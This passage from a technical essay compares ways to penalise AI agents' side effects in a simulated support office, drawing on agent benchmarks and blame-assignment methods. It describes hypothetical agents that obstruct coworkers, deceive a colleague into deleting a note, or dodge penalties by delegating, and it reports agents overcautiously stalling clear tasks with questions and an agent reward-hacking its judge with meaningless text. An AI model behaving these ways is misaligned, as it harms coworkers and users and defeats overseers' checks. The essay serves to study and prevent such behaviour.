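A penalty of 0 for the early deletion may be right if nobody needed the drafts. But the agent would also get a penalty of 0 for destroying a file that someone was still using at step 2, as long as the file was due for deletion at step 3. Comparing the desk at every step shows the difference in timing. For the same reason, *overcoming clinginess in impact measures* matches effects by time as well as by kind. In its example, an asteroid is due to hit the Earth, and an agent that causes similar destruction avoids the penalty only if it does so at the same moment and in the same way as the asteroid would.

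Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl developed a definition of *actual causation* that handles pre-emption. It lets us keep some facts as they were in the actual run while we change the suspected cause. In the actual run, the clean-up job deleted no drafts because they were already gone. If we keep that fact fixed and remove the agent's deletion, the drafts survive. By this definition, then, the agent's deletion caused their disappearance, and a penalty based on it would deduct 4 points.

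To use it, the designer needs a causal model that represents the agent's deletion and the job's deletion as separate events. A table of final records doesn't contain that information.

Actual causation doesn't help with the garbled address, because no bad outcome remains to explain. The wrong label would show up as a difference at the end if the warehouse had printed one at step 3. If nobody used the address, the error did no lasting harm, but only because Dana happened to replace it in time. Training an agent on end states would not discourage such errors in fields that coworkers regularly update.

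Penalising harmful steps directly can correct this. *RLVP* (2026) tests this on agents that do system administration and customer service. The agents receive a reward for the outcome and a penalty for harmful actions along the way. In one test, adding the penalty cut harmful actions roughly sixfold compared with rewarding the outcome alone, and the agent took about three times as many productive actions. The model was small and rarely finished the tasks under either method, so that test doesn't show how the penalty affects a competent agent's success.

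### Two refunds for one customer

Suppose the company owes a customer $50, and the agent and Dana each send $50 without checking with the other. The customer receives $50 too much. Either of them could have prevented the excess by not paying. If each is penalized for the whole excess, the penalties add up to $100 for a $50 error.

Hernán and Robins explain why the effect of one person's action can be undefined unless we specify what the others do. If Zeus would survive a transplant only when Hera doesn't receive one, the effect of his transplant depends on whether she receives one. Likewise, the agent's refund causes $50 of excess if Dana pays and none if she doesn't.

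Jaineet Shah used Shapley values to divide harm among an agent's steps, and they can also divide the excess among people. Each person's share is the average amount by which adding them to the calculation changes the excess, across all possible orders of adding people.

| Order | Excess added by the agent | Excess added by Dana |
|---|---|---|
| Agent, then Dana | $0 | $50 |
| Dana, then agent | $50 | $0 |
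| Average | $25 | $25 |

Effects measured separately often don't add up to the total effect. In the 2024 hospital study, the sum of the effects through the AI and through the clinician differed from the total effect by as much as 95%. Triantafyllou and colleagues divided this effect using Shapley values, which produce shares that always add up to the total.

For training, though, half the $50 penalty may be too small. Suppose Dana has already paid the customer, the agent earns 30 points for making a refund, and each excess dollar counts as one point. If the agent pays the customer again, it still gains 5 points with a penalty of 25, but loses 20 with a penalty of 50, which gives it a reason to check the account first. If Dana isn't being trained, nobody learns from her half of the penalty.

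The larger penalty follows the logic of *difference rewards*, which David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer developed for teams of learning agents. Each agent's reward is

$$D_i = G(z) - G(z_{-i})$$

Here $G(z)$ is the team's score for what everyone did, and $G(z_{-i})$ is the score with agent $i$ removed or replaced by a fixed default. The agent's choice doesn't affect the second term, so any choice that raises its own reward also raises the team's score. Whether the amounts add up to $100 doesn't matter here, because they are meant to guide each agent's decision rather than divide a bill.

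A do-nothing penalty makes a similar comparison but ignores whether a change is good or bad. The difference reward accounts for this, so a new sale after the refund notice could raise the agent's reward. But somebody has to write a team score that assigns a value to sales, complaints and everything else that matters.

The but-for test fails in the opposite direction if the agent and Dana both delete the same note at the same moment. Either deletion alone would have removed the note, so neither of them loses any points. Under Shapley shares, each loses half a point. But for the drafts that the agent deleted early, Shapley shares based on who *could* have deleted them would assign half the blame to the clean-up job, which never deleted anything.

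Shapley values also take much more computation as more people join the simulation. With the agent and ten coworkers, an exact calculation needs the outcome for each of 2,048 possible groups. If a full run takes 500 model calls, one episode could require about a million.

Rustagi and Saisubramanian (2024), in *Mitigating Side Effects in Multi-Agent Systems Using Blame Assignment*, propose a cheaper method for robots that cause harm only together, such as several warehouse robots blocking a corridor with large shelves. For each robot, they calculate how far the joint penalty could have fallen if only the things under that robot's control had been different. If $R$ is the joint penalty, $R^*$ is the highest possible joint penalty and $m_i$ is the lowest that robot $i$ could have achieved, its blame is

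$$B_i = R \cdot \frac{b_i}{\sum_j b_j}, \qquad b_i = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(R^* + R - m_i\big)$$

This leaves out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. For the double refund, the agent and Dana could each have reduced the excess from $50 to zero, so each is again blamed for $25. But the formula also assigns blame to people who could not have reduced the excess. If the highest possible penalty is $50 and the calculation includes a third coworker with no access to refunds, the agent and Dana are each blamed for $20 and the coworker for $10. The designer would have to exclude such bystanders before dividing the blame.

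## Judging recorded actions instead of comparing states

Comparing two copies of a database shows which records changed but not who changed them, so a designer who bases a penalty on states has to infer who made each change. A simulator can avoid this by logging the author of every change. The designer then ignores the entries from Dana, the customers and the clean-up job, and judges only the agent's *write actions*, meaning tool calls that change something instead of reading it. Background changes don't affect the score, and the designer doesn't need a reference state.

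Several recent tests of office agents judge recorded actions this way. They are used mostly for grading, but a designer could turn the same records into a penalty.

### Matching each write to an expected one

In Gaia2, the simulated phone whose clock runs while the model thinks, Froger and colleagues label every event as caused by the agent, the user or the environment. For each of 800 scenarios, a person listed the smallest set of write actions that completes the task and noted which must come before others. A program then compares the agent's write actions with this list.

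1. It checks that the agent used each write tool exactly as often as the list requires.
2. For each action on the list, it looks for a matching action by the agent. Details such as which email the agent answers must be identical, while a language model judges whether free text is equivalent.
3. It checks that the agent had already done everything the action depends on.
4. If the task sets a delay, such as ordering a cab after three minutes without a reply, the agent may act at most 5 seconds early or 25 seconds late.

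The agent can read without limit, but a single extra write fails the run. An agent that puts an event in the wrong place in the calendar and then corrects it still fails, because the log contains the error even though the final calendar is right.

On 450 runs that people had labelled, the program matched the labels 98% of the time. When the same language model received all the actions and criteria in one prompt, it matched the labels 72% of the time and was too lenient. Only 53% of the runs it passed were real successes, compared with 99% for the program. Splitting the judgment into small checks evidently made it much more reliable.

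The method assumes there is one correct set of writes. An agent that sends a message through the Messages app fails if the annotator used the Chats app. That is acceptable in a test whose instructions rule out alternatives, but in training it would penalize harmless variation.

Gaia2 also avoids most of the difficulty with people who react to the agent. In scenarios with several turns, the simulator can check the agent's work after each turn and continue only if the agent has passed so far. The scripted replies then always fit what the agent did, but the designer never learns how a coworker would respond to an unexpected lock.

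### Subtracting what the user authorised

SABench, the set of email, calendar and ticket tasks in *Task Success Is Not Enough*, lists the changes the user has permitted. After a run, a program collects the agent's successful writes and removes the permitted ones:

$$\text{CD}(\tau) = W(\tau) \setminus (A_{\text{explicit}} \cup A_{\text{implicit}})$$

Here $\tau$ is the record of the run, $W(\tau)$ is the set of writes, and the backslash means "leaving out". $A_{\text{explicit}}$ contains what the user authorised. $A_{\text{implicit}}$ allows only marking an email as read when the agent also answers, files or otherwise handles it. The remaining writes are *collateral damage*, or CD.

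In one task, the user asks for a reply to a client's complaint about a software timeout. Four of the eleven models sent the reply and also commented on a linked internal ticket. A test that checked only for the reply would have passed them.

To check whether the agent did its task, the program replays the agent's writes on the starting state and inspects the result. In an office with other actors, this *agent-only replay* would leave out everyone else's changes, and it could fail if the agent's work depends on them. For example, if Dana creates a case file and the agent adds a comment to it, the starting state has no file to comment on. The authorisation check avoids this problem because it can use the log directly.

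Among runs that met the goal, 12.8% also contained unauthorised writes, but this overstates the rate for clear requests. In 45 of the 201 tasks, the request is deliberately ambiguous, for example because two emails fit the user's description. Here, the agent should ask before changing anything, so no writes are permitted and there is no goal to check. Every run on these tasks therefore counts as meeting the goal. On the other 156 tasks, 4.1% of successful runs contained an unauthorised write.

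People also disagree about what a request permits. Three annotators judged 106 writes without seeing the program's verdicts, and they reached no clear majority on 28. On the other 78, the majority agreed with the program 72 times. In all six disagreements, the program flagged a write that most of the annotators would have allowed.

The formula doesn't penalise an agent for making the same authorised refund twice, because a set contains each item only once. Gaia2's count of tool calls would detect the second refund.

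### A fixed end state when others also write

*One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) returns to comparing states. Its simulator, Thinkingbox, contains 507 business tasks, each with a correct final database worked out in advance. A program checks the agent's final database against the correct one for wrong values, missing records and extra records. The agent can reach the correct state through any sequence of actions, and some tasks also check its final message.

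In nearly 80,000 failed runs by 12 models, 43% contained an unintended extra record or effect. About 81% ended normally after the agent had called at least one tool that changes data, so they might have looked successful without the database check.

A less strict test would miss such changes. *Δτ-Bench* (Qiao, Pan and colleagues, 2026) passes a run if its database changes include all the required ones. On the support desk, BLOCKER and CARELESS would both pass because both made the refund.

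The strict comparison works in Thinkingbox because only the agent can change the database; the simulated customer can talk but has no tools. If Dana and the clean-up job could also write to the database, CLEAN would fail against a target of the starting state plus the refund, because of five changes that others made. An agent could pass by blocking Dana and the job, then removing its blocks. The starting-state reference rewards the same interference, but under the strict comparison that interference would determine whether the agent passes at all.

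The annotator can add the five expected changes to the target, but a fixed target may still be wrong on a particular day. Suppose Dana corrects the address on 70% of days. CLEAN then fails on the other 30%, while an agent that knows the right address and enters it itself passes every day. The target would also have to include the two tickets the customer opens after getting the refund notice.

A simulator can calculate the target instead. The designer forks it at the start, has a script perform the annotated actions in the copy, and lets everyone else react, using the same random seed in both runs. The target then includes Dana's correction only on the days she makes it, and the customer's tickets because the refund has happened in the copy too. The designer still needs a correct solution for each task, and people may react differently if the agent makes the refund at a different time than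 the script.

### A contract for each event

Another option is to state what the agent should do when a particular event happens. Zeng, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *Async-RBench*, test agents that give parts of a task to helper agents and continue working while the results come in. A result may be late, outdated or a duplicate. Each of the 200 tasks has a contract for one such event, which the agent never sees. It can specify:

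- changes the agent must make,
- valid work it must preserve,
- changes it must avoid,
- checks it must repeat,
- conditions that must hold at the end.

The score gives equal weight to the process and the outcome:

$$\text{score} = 100 \cdot \frac{P + Q}{2}$$

$Q$ is the score for the conditions at the end. $P$ is the average for the other parts of the contract, leaving out any that don't apply. In one run, GPT-5.6 Terra added late requirements to a research proposal and kept the original goals, but never properly checked the revision. Nothing was prohibited in that case, so $P$ was 2/3, $Q$ was 1, and the score was 83.3.

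If the agent makes a prohibited change and later repairs it, the repair can raise $Q$ but doesn't restore the points lost in $P$. Still, if all the parts apply and the agent does everything else correctly, a repaired change lowers the score only from 100 to 87.5. A designer who wants to deter prohibited changes in training would have to give them more weight.

The nine models' average scores ranged from 19.2 to 45.1. Reference programs written for the individual events scored at least 96, so it is possible to satisfy the contracts. The models did worst on duplicate results, averaging 8.6, although the right response there is mainly to leave valid work alone. Some of those runs scored 0 because they ended before the result arrived.

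The events in Async-RBench are reports from helpers, but a designer could write a similar contract for Dana's correction. Under that contract, the agent must not have order B locked when Dana saves, must keep the address she enters, and must reread the order before printing a label. These terms would catch BLOCKER's lock and OVERWRITER's wrong address.

### The support desk in the log

Suppose the user has authorised only the refund on order A. The table compares the number of unauthorised writes with the number of records whose final state differs from that in the whole-episode do-nothing run. It leaves out the customer's two tickets. In the last row, the software requires a lock on order B for the refund, as in an earlier example, so the lock is authorised.

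| Behaviour | Unauthorised writes | Records that differ from the do-nothing run |
|---|---|---|
| CLEAN | 0 | 0 |
| CARELESS | 1 | 1 |
| OVERWRITER | 1 | 1 |
| BLOCKER | 2 | 7 |
| BLOCKER, reversing both settings after step 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Refund, after deleting the four drafts at step 1 | 4 | 0 |
| Refund, leaving the authorised lock on | 0 | 2 |

The log is better than a state comparison for detecting changes that later events hide. When the agent deletes the drafts early, the log contains four deletions under the agent's name.

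Judging recorded actions works less well for detecting obstruction. BLOCKER is penalized for pausing the job and locking the order, but not for the four surviving drafts or the wrong address, because logs don't record changes that never happened. BLOCKER's total is the same as with the stepwise reference without lookahead, so obstruction can still be worth the penalty if it speeds up the task enough.

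Counting writes also discourages repair, because switching the job back on and removing the lock add two more unauthorised writes. The designer can permit the agent to reverse its own changes, which removes the penalty for repairs but still gives the agent no reason to make them.

The forgotten lock gets no penalty because the agent was allowed to set it. Penalizing it would require a condition on that permission, such as requiring the agent to remove the lock before closing the ticket. A contract can include such a condition, but someone has to think of it beforehand.

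### Harm through other people and harm by omission

PERSUADER, the agent that falsely tells Dana a note is out of date, doesn't delete anything itself. The log shows a message from the agent and a deletion by Dana. If the user hasn't authorised messages to coworkers, the agent loses a point for the message, but the lost note doesn't add to the penalty. If such messages are a normal part of the job, the agent loses no points.

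Permission to send a message also does little to limit its content. In the SABench task about the client's complaint, the goal check requires only that a reply exists, so a reply full of false promises would pass. The language model in Gaia2 compares the text with an expected message, which offers some protection when the annotator foresaw the message.

Agents can also act through other programs. In one version of Gaia2, the main agent can't use the apps directly and has to ask other AI agents to use them. Froger and colleagues keep the same annotations for these scenarios, so the main agent still has to bring about the same writes. A designer who penalises unauthorised writes should also count those made by any assistant the agent instructs, or the agent could avoid the penalty by delegating. Counting Dana's writes as well would make the agent responsible for her decisions.

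Harm by omission may leave no unauthorised entry in the log. In the earlier data migration example, if the agent stops after moving 60 of the 100 addresses, every write in its log is authorised, but the other 40 are deleted with the old database. Comparing the result with a run in which the agent does nothing from the start would reveal the loss.

An agent can also avoid recorded violations by asking the user about everything. In SABench, Gemini 3.1 Pro made unauthorised writes in only 5.5% of runs, the lowest share of any model. But it also had the highest share of unambiguous tasks, 17.3%, in which it changed nothing, failed the goal and ended with a question. *Task Success Is Not Enough* recommends reporting this second share alongside the violations.

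### Shared accounts and indirect database changes

A simulator can record who made each change because every tool call passes through it. Logs from ordinary office software may be less clear. If the agent works through Dana's account, her correction and OVERWRITER's wrong address both appear under her name. Giving the agent its own login solves this, unless the agent can also create automatic rules whose later changes appear under the name "system".

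A single call can cause software to make changes beyond the one requested. *Beyond Approved Actions* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that, with the company's approval, marks an invoice as paid. The update sets off a database trigger, an automatic rule that creates a notification nobody approved. A log of the agent's calls contains the update but not the notification.

Their program, EffectMatch, can run the call inside a database transaction that it keeps open. It lists all the changes made in the transaction, compares them with the approved result, and cancels them if the two differ. Because the list covers only one execution, the method works even with a shared account. In a test with 12 business tasks, EffectMatch let every correct run through and rejected the wrong result in all 39 combinations of task and fault. It can't detect BLOCKER's later effects, because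 the transaction closes long before the clean-up job fails to run.

EffectMatch also ties each approval to the current state of the task, which would help with the double refund discussed earlier. If Dana has already paid the customer and the task state includes that payment, the approval for the agent's refund has expired. The agent's payment is then unauthorised, and the designer doesn't have to divide the blame.

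A log should record changes as well as requests. In *AGIBenchmark*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had tools return an unclear reply after an operation that either had or hadn't taken effect. Fifteen open models completed 67 of 180 runs when the operation had worked, and 14 of 180 when it hadn't. The first call looks the same in both cases, so only the resulting state shows whether the agent still has something to do.

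### The cost of annotation

A do-nothing run needs no annotation, whereas each of these tests depends on people deciding in advance what the agent may or should do. For Gaia2, several annotators checked every scenario, and a special editor made the work about five times faster than by hand. SABench reduces the effort by generating its 201 tasks from 47 templates. Thinkingbox inspected every task individually and kept only those with a single correct end state.

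Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that their contracts may leave out valid responses. They compared the automatic decisions with human judgments on 405 runs, and the two matched on 96.6% of the scored items, but this doesn't rule out good responses that were missing from the contract and that the reviewers didn't think of either.

The annotation work is manageable for a refund but much greater for an agent that runs the desk for a week. A designer could instead write one set of permissions for the whole job, allowing any support agent to make refunds, add comments and write to customers. This takes much less work than annotating each task, but it is less precise because it would allow a refund to the wrong customer.

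### Combining the log with a second run

The log and the do-nothing run miss different things, so a designer can use both:

1. Count the agent's unauthorised writes in the log.
2. Fork the simulator at the start and run the copy with an idle agent and a shared seed.
3. List the records that differ at the end, leaving out those the agent changed itself. The rest are indirect effects.
4. Give the two counts separate weights.

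$$\text{penalty} = \beta_D \cdot D + \beta_I \cdot I$$

$D$ is the number of unauthorised writes, and $I$ is the number of indirect effects. Separate weights are useful because the indirect effects include other people's sensible reactions to good work. In the earlier example, the agent could reduce its penalty by one point by closing the form that customers use to open tickets. If $\beta_D$ is 1 and $\beta_I$ is 0.25, closing the form adds 1 point to the penalty and removes only 0.5 by preventing two tickets, so the agent no longer benefits from closing it. If the refund led to five tickets, closing the form would reduce the penalty again.

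The lower weight also reduces the penalty for real damage. BLOCKER's penalty falls from 9 to 3.75, counting the customer's two tickets. If messages to coworkers are authorised, PERSUADER loses 0.75 points and CARELESS loses 1.5, so the penalty again favours manipulating Dana.

The designer can change the second run to avoid penalizing ordinary reactions. The agent in the copy repeats its *authorised* writes at the same times, rather than idling, and skips its other writes. Any remaining differences come from the unauthorised writes. The table includes the customer's two tickets, and PERSUADER's message counts as unauthorised.

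| Behaviour | Unauthorised writes | Indirect effects, do-nothing run | Indirect effects, run with authorised writes only |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLEAN | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| CARELESS | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| OVERWRITER | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| PERSUADER | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| BLOCKER | 2 | 7 | 5 |
| Refund, then close the ticket form | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Refund, leaving the authorised lock on | 0 | 3 | 0 |

The refund now happens in both runs, so CLEAN receives no penalty for the tickets. Closing the form now brings a larger penalty than leaving it open, because the customer opens the two tickets in the copy but can't in the actual run. BLOCKER is again responsible for all five of its consequences.

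The drawback of this version is that it doesn't penalise anything that follows from an authorised write. The forgotten lock is in both runs, so the agent gets no penalty for Dana's failed correction. It would get none for the abandoned migration for the same reason. Penalising the agent in these cases requires either a contract or the do-nothing run.

The authorised writes may also make no sense without the unauthorised ones, for example when the agent adds a permitted comment to a file it wasn't allowed to create. This run also depends on how the agent behaved, so training attempts can't share it as they can a do-nothing run. The designer can skip it whenever the log contains no unauthorised writes, because it would then be the same as the agent's actual run.

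### Training with these signals

Li and colleagues used Thinkingbox's verdict as a reward for training language models. An attempt earns 1 if it passes every check and 0 otherwise, so a single unwanted change reduces the reward to 0. Their training method compares eight attempts at the same task and makes the model more likely to repeat those that scored above average. The success rate of a model with 27 billion parameters rose from 51.7% to 60.8% on the 507 test tasks, none of which were used in training. This result doesn't show how much of the improvement came from fewer unwanted changes.

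A pass-or-fail reward also gives the model no reason to limit damage once an attempt has failed. Erasing one note and erasing a hundred both earn 0. If all eight attempts fail, they earn the same reward, so comparing them provides no training signal. A penalty for each unauthorised write would distinguish between these attempts.

Froger and colleagues also used their verifier as a reward, and the agent learned to exploit it. In search tasks, the only expected write is the final answer. The agent began filling its answers with increasingly complex code-like text that contained no useful information but led the language model judging them to accept wrong answers. Adding a check on the text's style stopped this. A penalty that relies on a language model to compare messages could have the same weakness, while checks of record numbers and tool names are less vulnerable.

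Neither training run subtracts a graded penalty for unauthorised writes. The deduction for harmful actions in *RLVP*, described earlier, comes closer to one.

Instructions can reduce unauthorised writes without any training. *Task Success Is Not Enough* tested a prompt that told three models to ask before making an external change or changing anything the user hadn't named. On 115 of the riskier tasks, the share of runs with unauthorised writes fell by 52% to 71%. The share of runs that met the goal fell by 13 to 17 percentage points, partly because the test ends when the agent asks a question and nobody answers it.
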